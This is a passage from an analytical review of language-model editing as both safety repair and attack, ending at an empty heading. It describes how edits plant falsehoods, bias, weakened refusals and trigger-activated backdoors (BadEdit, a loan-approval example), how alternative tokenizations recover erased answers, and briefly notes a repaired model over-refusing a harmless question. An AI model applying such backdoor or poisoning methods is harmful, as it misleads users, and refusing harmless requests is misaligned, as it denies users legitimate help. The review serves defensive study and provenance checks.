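In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare model editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Such an attack might slightly alter a picture of a panda so that the classifier labels it a gibbon, although a person still sees a panda. Model editing also involves finding the smallest change that produces a chosen output, but the change is to the model's weights instead of the picture. Liu and colleagues argue that nothing in the method guarantees that the change works through the meaning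 of a sentence. It might only link two words.

Liu and colleagues tested this with the word "not". In one example, they edited a model to give Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but write something else if the sentence ends in "is not". They also made the opposite edit, which teaches the model that her mother tongue "is not English", and tried both sentences again.

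Liu and colleagues did this with nine locate-and-edit methods, including MEMIT, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits for each of four sets of facts, in batches of 100. They counted a completion only if it matched the planted answer exactly, which is stricter than the check in most papers that the new answer has become more probable than the old one. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3.

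| Planted answer given (%) | Edit "is", query "is" | Edit "is", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On three of the four datasets, the figures are high even where the edit and the query disagree. They would be low there if the edits worked through meaning. The other eight methods produced similar results. After a normal edit on CounterFact, models edited with these methods gave the planted answer to between 67% and 77% of the negated queries.

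Much of this is explained by how these methods choose the key for an edit. They take it from the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "Darrieux". A language model processes text from left to right, so the vector at that token cannot depend on later words. The key is therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not", and the edited matrix returns the same value. The word "not" can only make a difference later in the model, and the edit includes nothing to make that happen.

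But if Meng and colleagues are right about how models recall facts, the same is true of facts that a model learned in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models complete negated sentences, so we can't check this. The original model might also have produced some of these completions, because "not English" was a true and natural thing to write about Darrieux before the edit. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 69.4% the edit caused.

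Liu and colleagues also overstate their result. They write that every method collapses on every dataset, but after a normal edit with any of the nine methods, Llama 3 gave the planted answer to only 4 to 8% of negated queries on WikiCounterfact. On the looser measure, which compares probabilities, the figure was 76 to 81%. The edited models evidently still assigned the planted answer a higher probability than the old one, but mostly wrote something else.

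In another test, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. They left out statements that a model had called true both before and after the edit, so every success is a judgement that changed from false to true. With MEMIT on CounterFact, Llama 3 called 64.6% of the statements true and Qwen 37.3%, although they had completed 98.2% and 93.4% of the sentences with the planted answer. An edited model will therefore often write that Darrieux's mother tongue is English but call the same statement false. Still, a bare link between a name and a word is unlikely to reverse almost two thirds of Llama 3's judgements, so these edits probably carry some meaning.

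Liu and colleagues blame the lack of negative examples, because an edit teaches the model when to write "English" but not when to avoid it. Defenders of safety repairs can answer that their methods include such examples. DELMAN requires the model to keep answering "What is a bomb?" as before, and DINM does the same with one ordinary request. DINM's refusals also carried over to new questions inside new jailbreaks, which a link between two words would not explain.

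Other results for these two methods do look like shortcuts. DELMAN stopped most attacks even when it tied the refusal to an arbitrary word in the request, and models edited with DINM refused to name the seat of the International Criminal Court. A repaired model that refuses a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one is making the same kind of mistake as a model that ignores "not". To catch this, a defender would have to test the repaired model on harmless questions that use the same words as harmful ones.

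### The damage from repeated edits

A company that edited its model after every reported failure would soon have made dozens of edits. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of that many edits. They inserted facts from CounterFact one after another and then gave the models standard tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. To assess safety, they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which asks the model to sort statements into hateful and harmless ones. The table shows part of the results for Llama2-7B.

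| Llama2-7B (% correct) | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.9 | 14.4 | 25.2 | 42.8 |
| ROME, 20 edits | 44.2 | 14.9 | 24.1 | 42.8 |
| ROME, 50 edits | 27.0 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 41.0 |
| ROME, 100 edits | 0.1 | 1.6 | 27.3 | 49.8 |
| MEMIT, 50 edits | 45.7 | 15.1 | 24.0 | 43.1 |
| MEMIT, 100 edits | 44.3 | 9.9 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| MEND, 1,000 edits | 45.7 | 16.0 | 24.9 | 43.1 |

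Guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means the model no longer gives readable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or the related method PMET, the models produced only empty or random text.

The damage is harder to notice at an earlier stage. One of the arithmetic problems asks for a program's total downloads over three months, given 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer than that in the third. The unedited Llama2-7B correctly answered 366. After 50 edits unrelated to arithmetic, the model still wrote readable sentences, but it answered 9 when edited with ROME and 306 when edited with MEMIT.

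Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. Their results for the safety-trained model Llama2-7B-chat give some support for this. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 30.2% to 25.0% after 50 edits with ROME, about 43 fewer correct answers. The score was 28.2% after 50 edits with MEMIT and 29.5% after 1,000 with MEND, so the loss depends heavily on the method.

The ToxiGen scores are hard to interpret. Several ruined models score exactly 43.33% or 56.67%, which add up to 100%, as one would expect from models that give every statement the same label. The unedited Llama2-7B does no better, at 42.8%. More importantly, neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The results show that making many factual edits can leave a model less truthful, often while it loses other abilities, but they don't show that the model becomes easier to jailbreak.

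Defenders of editing can reply that a stopgap doesn't need many edits. With most of the methods, fewer than 20 edits left Llama2-7B almost unchanged, so a company that retrains regularly might never make enough edits to damage its model. But the safe number of edits varies by model. PMET left Llama2-7B's general scores nearly intact after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero after 20.

It is also unclear whether larger models are safer to edit. Li and colleagues say they are, but their results for ROME on Pythia models of different sizes show no consistent trend. After ten edits, the two smallest models, with 160 and 410 million weights, scored zero on MMLU. The model with 1 billion weights still scored about 25%, while the one with 12 billion fell from 26.2% to 2.6%. MEMIT did little harm at any size.

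### Why models collapse, and two ways to prevent it

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, traced the collapse to particular parts of the edited matrices. They used singular value decomposition to split the MLP matrices of LLaMA3-8B into simple parts ordered by size. When they kept only the largest parts, which made up 5% of the total by singular value, the model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on a set of language tests. Disturbing the largest parts caused a sharp loss, while disturbing the smallest by the same amount did almost nothing.

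To see what editing does to these parts, they made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. The success of the edits and the model's general abilities held up at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. Over the same period, the directions of the largest parts turned until they were nearly at right angles to the originals.

The timing doesn't fit perfectly. The overall similarity between the old and new large parts dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model had already begun to fail. Better evidence comes from REVIVE, a method that protects the large parts. It first writes an edit in terms of the original matrix's own directions:

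$$\Delta W = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\mathsf T}$$

Here the u's and v's are the output and input directions from the decomposition of W, and α_ij measures how strongly the edit connects input direction j to output direction i. REVIVE then picks the smallest k for which the k largest singular values make up a chosen share τ of the total. It deletes every term that involves one of these k directions:

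$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>k}\sum_{j>k} \alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\mathsf T}$$

Suppose W is a 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first direction holds three quarters of the total, so with τ = 0.7 the method protects only that one. An edit of [[0.2, 0.1], [0.5, 0.4]] becomes [[0, 0], [0, 0.4]]. For the key (1, 1), the original edit changes the output by (0.3, 0.9) and the filtered edit changes it by (0, 0.4). The filter removes much of the edit here, but a real matrix has thousands of directions, which leaves far more room for an edit outside the protected ones.

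After 10,000 edits to LLaMA3, MEMIT with REVIVE still had an efficacy of 83.45% on zsRE, while MEMIT alone degraded rapidly. This suggests that damage to the large parts contributes to the collapse, although the filter also makes every edit smaller, which might help by itself. REVIVE could also make malicious edits harder to undo, because Youssef and colleagues' method reverses edits by dropping the largest parts of the edited matrix and might miss an edit that stays out of them.

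Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editing methods that already withstand long sequences, such as UltraEdit. These methods calculate each change from a vector z, which combines the input to the matrix with the gradient at its output. Before using z, they put it on a common scale:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

The mean m and the standard deviation σ come from all the edits so far. If 900 edits have a mean of 2.0 and the next 100 have a mean of 3.0, m rises to 2.1. Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UltraEdit and with a similar method, RLEdit. When they removed the rescaling, performance collapsed at once. With the rescaling, the second half of the edits worked better after the first half than without it. One would expect the opposite if each edit used up some of the model's capacity.

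They attribute this to early edits improving the estimates of m and σ, so that later changes stay limited in size and interfere less with one another. Their proof assumes, among other things, that all edits come from the same distribution and that the gradients settle down over time. A long list of encyclopaedia facts may fit these assumptions, but safety repairs respond to new kinds of failure, so each may differ from the last. Although UltraEdit holds up over thousands of factual edits, it seriously harmed two of the six models in Sun and colleagues' work on secure code after only 710 edits.

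### Old answers under a different encoding

An edit can also pass the usual tests even though the model can still give the old answer. There is usually more than one way to split the same text into tokens. "Basketball", for example, could be a single token or "basket" followed by "ball". The standard software always splits a given text the same way, and editing methods work with that split, but models can still understand many others.

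In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits really replace what a model knows. Their method, Toketive, asks an edited model the same question in alternative encodings. They tried it on six datasets and five models with 8 to 13 billion weights. They covered six techniques, among them MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and included machine unlearning, which removes a fact without replacing it. Overall, 38.6% of the alternative encodings brought back the model's original answer.

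The spillover formula for ROME suggests why an edit can fail when the same name is encoded differently. An edit affects a key in proportion to its overlap with the edited key. Another encoding of the name produces a somewhat different key, which may receive only part of the change, so the model can still give the old answer. An edit to Michael Jordan that is narrow enough to leave Kobe Bryant unchanged can also miss "Michael Jordan" in an unusual encoding.

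Toketive uses the model's answers to detect whether a fact has changed and to identify the original. It detected changed facts with an F1 score of 84.2%. F1 combines the share of changed facts found with the share of alarms that are correct. The original answer was among Toketive's five most frequent candidates in 74.5% of cases. The two scores are 26.2% and 21.7% higher than those of the best rival methods. Toketive needs neither the original model nor extra training.

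This method is an attack when used on a model that was edited to remove private data, but it could also reveal a malicious edit and help recover the original answer. The defender would have to ask about the edited fact, though, and checking many facts would produce many false alarms. If the method were right 84% of the time on both changed and unchanged facts, and an attacker had edited ten facts out of 10,000, it would flag about eight of the ten and about 1,600 unchanged facts.

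The attacker also needs control over how text is split into tokens and access to the model's internal vectors. Anyone who downloads open weights has both. A customer of a hosted service normally sends plain text, which the company's software splits into tokens, so a company that repairs a hosted model is much less exposed to the attack.

Baser and colleagues also tested a defence. They made further edits using the encodings that had brought back old answers, and fewer encodings brought them back afterwards. But these edits also changed more of the neighbouring knowledge. Fine-tuning the model on the new fact suppressed the old answer under alternative encodings better than editing did, but its side effects on related facts were 5.2 times as large. They call this a trade-off between robustness and locality, meaning that an edit that works on more forms of a question also changes more answers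 that should stay the same.

### Whether a repair erases harmful behaviour or covers it up

Toketive's results make it less convincing that DINM partly removes the toxicity of the weights it edits, as Wang and colleagues claim, where SFT and DPO may only suppress it. The results don't refute this claim, because Baser and colleagues tested neither DINM nor refusals. But MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which they did test, also rewrite the stored association itself, at least in theory, and the old answer was often still available after the edit. Fine-tuning, which Baser and colleagues likewise describe as mainly suppressing outputs, hid the old answer more thoroughly. Changing the weights where a behaviour seems to sit therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour has gone.

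DINM might still hold up better than MEMIT under other encodings, because it trains the matrix on a whole answer and doesn't depend on the key of a single name. A direct test would be to give a repaired model harmful requests in other encodings and count the refusals.

Safety repairs seem to face a similar trade-off between reach and side effects. Wang and colleagues compared DINM with FT-L, a simpler fine-tuning method, on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. FT-L raised the question-answering score slightly, to 55.7, but only 38.8% of its answers were safe on the hardest variant, which put a new question inside a new jailbreak. DINM reached 77.5% on that variant, and its question-answering score was 53.4. Its answers to harmful requests also became less fluent, scoring 5.28 compared with the original model's 6.66. Part of the difference comes from a sentence that DINM adds to every query, so the comparison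 doesn't isolate the effect of the edit.

### Edits under later fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a model after its developer releases it. If fine-tuning removes edits, a safety repair could disappear without anyone noticing. If it doesn't, customers could unknowingly pass on a malicious edit.

The closest evidence on safety repairs comes from Sun and colleagues' work on secure code, where the repairs on average survived further training. But that training penalized changes to the edited weights in order to preserve the repair, and a customer who doesn't know which weights the developer edited can't apply such a penalty. Wang and colleagues tested each model immediately after the DINM edit, so their scores don't measure whether the repair survives further training.

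Long sequences of edits are weaker evidence, since later edits change the same matrices as earlier ones. DELMAN's repairs still worked after three further rounds, but many of MEMIT's factual edits failed once Zhang and colleagues had made more than about 1,000. Ordinary fine-tuning differs because it usually makes small changes to many matrices. LoRA leaves the edited matrix unchanged and adds a separate correction to its output, so the edit is still in the weights even if the model's answer changes.

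None of this would justify relying on fine-tuning to remove a malicious edit, or assuming that a repair will survive fine-tuning. A company that depends on a repair would need to repeat its safety tests after each later round of training.

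## The case that malicious editing is a distinct threat without defences

The flaws that weaken safety repairs also hamper attackers. An edit that fails to account for the word "not" or ruins a model's arithmetic is a poor way to plant false information. In their 2025 paper *Position*, Youssef and colleagues argue that malicious edits are still a serious threat. They write that editing tools are inexpensive to run, easy to get, effective and hard to notice. Researchers have already used them to do harm in experiments. Modified models circulate without verification, and neither users nor institutions are aware of the danger.

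### Cheap and precise tools

Anyone can download the code for most editing methods. Free libraries such as EasyEdit apply several methods to many models through a simple interface, so an attacker needs little technical skill. ROME and MEMIT need only one example per fact, whereas Youssef and colleagues estimate that changing a fact takes hundreds of examples with LoRA and similar light forms of fine-tuning, and thousands with full fine-tuning.

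That estimate probably exaggerates the difference, since Meng and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL also worked with one fact at a time. But fine-tuning corrupted neighbouring facts far more than ROME did, so the main advantage of editing for an attacker is that it leaves fewer other errors for people to notice.

The precision of malicious edits is also why Youssef and colleagues consider them a new kind of risk, even though unedited models already contain bias and falsehoods. Many tests for bias and misinformation look for patterns across a large number of answers, so they may miss a single altered answer.

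### Who is exposed

Anyone can download a language model from a site such as Hugging Face, change it and publish the result there under a similar name. These sites don't check whether the weights came from the training that the publisher describes. Youssef and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a model for summarising news. People have a reason to download it because it summarises news better than the original, but it also contains edits that push readers towards a political view.

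Users tend to find fluent text credible, and if they do spot an error, they are unlikely to suspect an edit. When the paper came out, governments weren't paying much attention to this threat either. Australia and Japan had no specific AI laws, the United States had just revoked its 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the rules in California and China dealt mainly with training and its data. The EU's AI Act, however, requires measures against deliberate tampering with models.

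Youssef and colleagues divide the people affected into four groups and rate each one.

| Group | Vulnerability | Impact of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Creators, who build models from scratch | Low | High |
| Fine-tuners, who adapt models to a field | Low | Medium |
| Direct users, who run open models themselves or through an online service | Medium | Medium |
| Indirect users, who read or use what a model produced | High | Medium |

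These ratings are judgements unsupported by measurements. The paper also rates the likelihood of an attack as high for all four groups, so the likelihood ratings don't help anyone decide whom to protect first.

A model's creators have little to fear from malicious editing except by their own employees, but a tampered copy of an open model such as Llama 3 could reach millions of people through other companies' products. A programmer who uses a tampered code-writing model might ship insecure software. A journalist who polishes articles with an edited model could pass falsehoods on to many readers. Those readers are the most exposed and can do the least about it, because they may not know that a model was involved. Any check would have to happen earlier, on the hosting site or at the newspaper.

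### Planted falsehoods

Much of the evidence for actual harm comes from *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, in which Chen, Huang and colleagues planted falsehoods in five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They did this with ROME, by fine-tuning a single layer, and with a simple in-context edit that states the falsehood in the input. Some were everyday claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips. Others were specialist claims, such as that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede myelination (the growth of a sheath around nerve fibres).

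The researchers asked the edited models about each claim directly and also asked related questions, for instance about "immunizations" instead of "vaccines". The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer, averaged over the five models.

| Planted answer given (%) | Everyday claim, direct question | Everyday claim, related question | Specialist claim, direct question | Specialist claim, related question |
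|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73.6 | 50.4 | 65.2 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 60.2 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 31.6 |
| In-context edit | 92.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 53.4 |

Before editing, the models gave the planted answer to at most 5% of the direct questions, so all three methods had a large effect, but its size varied a lot between models. After fine-tuning on everyday falsehoods, Llama 3 gave the planted answer to 88% of direct questions, while the older of two Mistral models gave it to only 29%.

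Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday falsehoods are easier to plant than specialist ones. The difference is modest on direct questions, and is reversed for some models. It is much clearer on related questions, where everyday falsehoods were more successful with every model and method. A specialist falsehood planted with ROME usually affected only questions close to the one used for the edit.

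In-context edits worked best, but they aren't stored in the weights, so they have little to do with tampered downloads. To use such an edit against someone else, an attacker would have to alter that person's messages before they reach the model.

### Falsehoods in longer reasoning

A planted falsehood does more damage if it also changes the model's answers to questions that depend on it. Suppose an edit makes a model output that Michael Jordan plays baseball. The model should now answer nine when asked how many players a team in his sport has on the field, although nobody edited that answer.

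*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both simple questions and multi-step questions like these, which need two or more facts. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. A multi-step answer counts as correct if it follows from the planted facts.

| Llama3-8B-Instruct (%) | Planted answer, simple question | Multi-step answer, before edit | Multi-step answer, after edit | Locality |
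|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.1 | 15.6 | 21.0 | 41.7 |
| MEMIT | 72.1 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| IKE (in-context) | 60.3 | 13.8 | 30.1 | 64.1 |
| WISE (added memory) | 100.0 | 13.3 | 47.9 | 100.0 |

With ROME, the model nearly always repeated the falsehood but seldom reasoned from it. ROME's multi-step score rose by only about five points, and MEMIT's rose by one. Mistral and Qwen models of similar size gave much the same results. A falsehood written into the weights therefore works mainly as a wrong answer to a particular question. With WISE, the model reasoned from the falsehood much more, but an attacker would have to distribute WISE's separate memory along with the model.

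Mao and colleagues also tested in-context edits on larger models. The most successful method breaks a question into steps and looks up the planted fact when a step needs it. With that method, DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer that followed from the planted facts in 70% of cases, and in 46% when the researchers planted all 3,000 falsehoods at once. They suggest that better reasoning may help a model spread a falsehood. That is plausible, although these tests mostly measure how well a model uses information given in its context.

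The same work found that falsehoods resembling real news, such as a change of office-holder, carried over to multi-step questions more often than arbitrary falsehoods did. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the news-like falsehoods carried over 46% of the time, compared with 21% for the arbitrary ones. But the news-like edits came from real updates, and a recent model might already have learned some of them in training.

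False claims can also spread from one model to another. Youssef and colleagues describe an experiment in which unedited models gradually adopted planted claims during long conversations with edited ones. The spread lasted longer when the unedited models later consulted records of these chats. However, the researchers had first trained the edited models to be more persuasive, so the experiment did not test editing alone.

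### How well the edits stay hidden

Mao and colleagues write that malicious edits are hard to detect because they leave a model's general abilities largely intact. Their locality scores complicate this claim, since ROME and MEMIT changed between half and two thirds of the answers to unrelated questions, depending on the model. Someone with the original model could see these changes by asking both models the same questions, but someone with only the edited model would see a number of odd answers and have nothing to compare them with.

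The claim rests on general tests run after only five edits, in which the models' scores barely changed. For the bias edits, the figures in *EditRisk-Bench* match those published earlier by Chen and colleagues to the last decimal, including the standard deviations. They are probably the same measurements, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result. Both papers also report a score of 99.6% for the unedited Llama 3 on the arithmetic test GSM8K. This is far higher than models of this size normally achieve, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal any damage.

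Even if a general test detected an edit, the score wouldn't be enough to tell an attack from a repair. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the unedited Llama 3 scored 62.4%. It scored 61.1% after Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant misinformation, and 59.9% after they used it to correct errors instead.

### Bias beyond the planted sentence

Chen and colleagues also planted stereotypes, such as the claim that the student who is poor at maths is female. They then told the model that a girl and a boy had joined a maths class and asked which was the poor performer. The right answer is that nobody can tell. After ROME edits, Llama 3 gave the biased answer to 92% of the gender questions, up from 44%, and to all of the race questions, up from 15%. The percentages move in steps of about four points, which suggests that each question set had only about 25 questions.

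Planting one sentence in Llama 3 made the model more biased in general. After a sentence about gender, it also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues call the damage to fairness catastrophic. The effect appeared with ROME and fine-tuning and was much weaker with in-context edits.

Part of this may come from the scoring, which counts an answer such as "unknown" as unbiased and any definite answer, such as "female" or "Native American man", as biased. Each of these edits taught the model to name a person when it should have said it couldn't tell. If the model learned to do this generally, its bias score would rise in every category even without new prejudice. Testing an edit that planted a harmless guess would help distinguish a general habit of guessing from new prejudice. Either way, a model that guesses who is a good job candidate would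 still be harmful in practice.

### Harmful answers and hidden triggers

An edit can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert a single unethical answer into the safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat. They then asked the edited model other harmful questions, some on the same topic as the edit and some on different ones, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The table covers the six sensitive topics in a dataset they built for the purpose.

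| Unethical answers (%) | Same topic, before | Same topic, after | Other topics, before | Other topics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons technology | 35.3 | 74.3 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 19.5 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| Fake news and propaganda | 30.1 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Hate speech | 24.6 | 53.4 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Controlling learners' thoughts | 30.7 | 38.4 | 24.3 | 29.1 |

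Within the edited topic, a single example raised the share of unethical answers by 30 percentage points on average. The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU stayed within half a point of the original.

Youssef and colleagues cite this work as showing that such an edit also leads to more unethical answers on other topics. The evidence for that is weak. The share of unethical answers on other topics rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or three to four answers out of 150. On a second dataset, which covers ten milder topics such as history and business, that share rose after three of the edits, fell after five and stayed the same after two.

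Hazra and colleagues make the effect look larger by counting answers that went from ethical to unethical. After the edit on fake news, 16.2% of answers on other topics changed this way, but 12.2% changed the opposite way, so much of the change may be due to chance. They conclude that the effect is mostly confined to the edited topic. By contrast, the refusals produced by the safety repair DELMAN did carry over to other topics, though it used many more examples.

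Even within a topic, the result depends heavily on the model. When Hazra and colleagues repeated the test on a Mistral model, the average share of unethical answers rose by less than three percentage points, and the share for fake news halved. On Google's Gemma, the average rose by eight points. Only Llama-2-7b became much less safe across most topics.

Perhaps the most worrying use of editing is to insert a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger. In an example from Youssef and colleagues, a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model approves every application that contains the attacker's chosen words. They report that BadEdit, a method for inserting backdoors, needs only 15 examples and two minutes, doesn't harm the model's other abilities, and produces backdoors that survive later fine-tuning. A similar method called MEGen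 builds on MEMIT. Another, described by Wang and colleagues, creates backdoors triggered by a whole concept instead of fixed words, which makes the trigger harder to find.

Backdoors make a stronger case for the threat than planted facts do, because few people will hit on a secret trigger by accident, while anyone who asks about vaccines may come across a planted falsehood. BadEdit's backdoors also survived fine-tuning, so a company can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

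### Demonstrations and real incidents

All of these results come from experiments. The best-known case outside a laboratory is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin modified the open model GPT-J-6B to spread misinformation on one subject and perform normally otherwise. When asked who first landed on the moon, the modified model named Yuri Gagarin.

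Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made the original. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that this wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but didn't mention the planted falsehood. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking its rules. Huynh told Vice that these people probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it.

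PoisonGPT showed that an edited model could get onto the site. It is weaker evidence of whether the site's checks would catch one, because Mithril itself publicised the model. Mithril also had a commercial interest in the problem, since it was selling a way to prove which data a model was trained on.

Some security catalogues don't clearly separate demonstrations from attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls PoisonGPT a "demo" but lists it among case studies based on "incidents". Another entry, *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, is also a demonstration, in which a researcher used EasyEdit to show that someone could plant false facts in a Llama 2 model.

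Criminals have put harmful models on Hugging Face, but the reported attacks differ from malicious editing. Synacktiv, a security company, describes models whose files contained hidden code. Loading such a file could give an outsider control of the computer, whatever the model had learned. Scanning the file for code can catch this attack but not an edited fact, which only slightly changes the model's numbers.

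None of these sources documents a malicious edit by a real attacker, though Chen and colleagues suppose that people may already have used editing to plant harm in open models. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because hardly anyone checks published models for edits. Still, the threat is a forecast from experiments, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

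### The defences that existed by April 2025

Wang and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote in their April 2025 survey that "no research has been done to make a specific defense against such attacks." *Has this Fact been Edited?* (May 2024) presents a classifier that separates edited facts from those a model learned in training, and it names malicious editing as a reason for the work. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (September 2024) tries to tell malicious edits from harmless ones, though its best classifier was wrong in 13.82% of cases.

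A third line of work from 2024 went beyond detecting attacks and tried to undo edits. Youssef and colleagues describe using specially trained tokens to recover a model's original answers after in-context edits with IKE. The survey lists IKE among the methods that attackers can use, so this was a specific defence against one of the attacks it covers.

No defence suited the most likely victim, someone who has downloaded a model and doesn't know what to look for, and Wang and colleagues would have been right to say so. The classifiers needed a list of suspect facts and examples of edited and unedited facts to learn from. They also performed poorly on some editing methods, particularly for facts unlike the training examples. The reversal technique worked only on edits in the input, so it would not help with a downloaded model whose weights had been edited.

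In *Position*, Youssef and colleagues call for methods to determine from the weights alone whether anyone has edited a model and which facts changed, and for ways to reverse the edits. A bank or newspaper could then check a model once, before using it, instead of monitoring every answer. They attempted part of this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*.

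## The case for treating malicious edits as ordinary tampering

Software companies have long worried that someone might alter a program on its way to the user. Their usual defence is to check that the file matches the one the developer released, which detects a change whatever its effect. A model is also a set of files, and an edit made with ROME or MEMIT changes some of the numbers in them. On this view, a malicious edit needs no special defence because the ordinary check already catches it.

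Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend starting with this check. Their joint guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Provenance is the record of where a file came from. A company can learn how a model behaves by questioning it, but no number of questions will establish which model it is.

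Comparing a model's file with the original detects a change however small or well hidden it is, which is a big advantage over testing the model's answers. The same report describes BadEngram, an attack that planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. The comparison would reveal that change at once.

### How hashing and signing work

The check relies on a hash, a number calculated from the entire content of a file. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Two different files could share a hash, but no such pair is known for SHA-256.

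A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends listing the hashes of all these files in one document, the manifest. For files f₁ to fₙ with names p₁ to pₙ, the manifest M and its signature s are

$$M = \{(p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\}, \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(M, k_{\text{private}})$$

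where H is the hash function. The producer signs with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. The hashes alone would not be enough, because an attacker who can replace the weights on a website can often replace a list of hashes there too.

Before using the model, a company decides whose signature it will accept. It then checks the signature on the manifest, recalculates the hashes of the files on its own disk, f′₁ to f′ₙ, and accepts the model only if

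$$\mathrm{Verify}(M, s, k_{\text{public}}) = \text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad H(f'_i) = H(f_i)\ \text{for every } i$$

CoSAI wants users to check a model's signature right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it. It also wants hosting sites to check signatures when they receive a model.

A mismatch proves that the file differs from the one the producer signed, but it doesn't show what changed, who changed it or why. A faulty download also fails the check. An in-context edit passes the check because it changes only the text that the model receives.

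### Restoring the original

A company that finds its copy of a model doesn't match the signed original can delete the copy and download the original again. It doesn't have to find the altered fact or work out the old answer, and it doesn't risk damaging the model by trying to remove the edit. If the company had fine-tuned its copy, it may have to repeat the fine-tuning unless it kept a signed copy of the fine-tuned version.

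Signatures also help distinguish repairs from attacks, which general tests could not do in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Both change the model's hashes, but the developer can sign a repaired version, while an outsider who edits the weights can't sign as the developer.

Google (2023) argued that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model would either fail the check or lead investigators to whoever signed it. The check does protect a user who requires EleutherAI's signature. But the attacker could have signed the model as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid. A user who overlooked the missing letter in the model's name might also overlook it in the signer's. Investigators could trace the attacker only if the account behind the signature belonged to an identifiable person.

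### The objections in the position paper

Youssef and colleagues answer three objections to their warning about malicious editing, but none of them is that integrity checks would be enough.

Editing can damage a model, but that is a weak reason to dismiss it as a weapon, because an attacker may need only one edit and many single edits do little visible damage. Some single edits with ROME have made a model collapse. Youssef and colleagues reply that improved versions of ROME avoid these collapses and that most other kinds of editing seem free of such side effects so far. Their claim about other kinds of editing was too optimistic, since DEFER\*, an added module, also made models worse at programming in Sun and colleagues' tests.

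Another objection is that most people use commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves. They add that an employee with access to the weights could edit a commercial model too. They don't estimate how many people either danger affects. People who run a model themselves can at least hash its files, which customers of a hosted service never receive.

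Critics also say that the risks aren't new. Others reply that edits are more precise than a model's ordinary errors. Someone who sees editing as ordinary tampering can accept this and still prefer to check the model file. Youssef and colleagues partly agree, since they want hosting sites to verify where modified models come from.

### What hosting sites check

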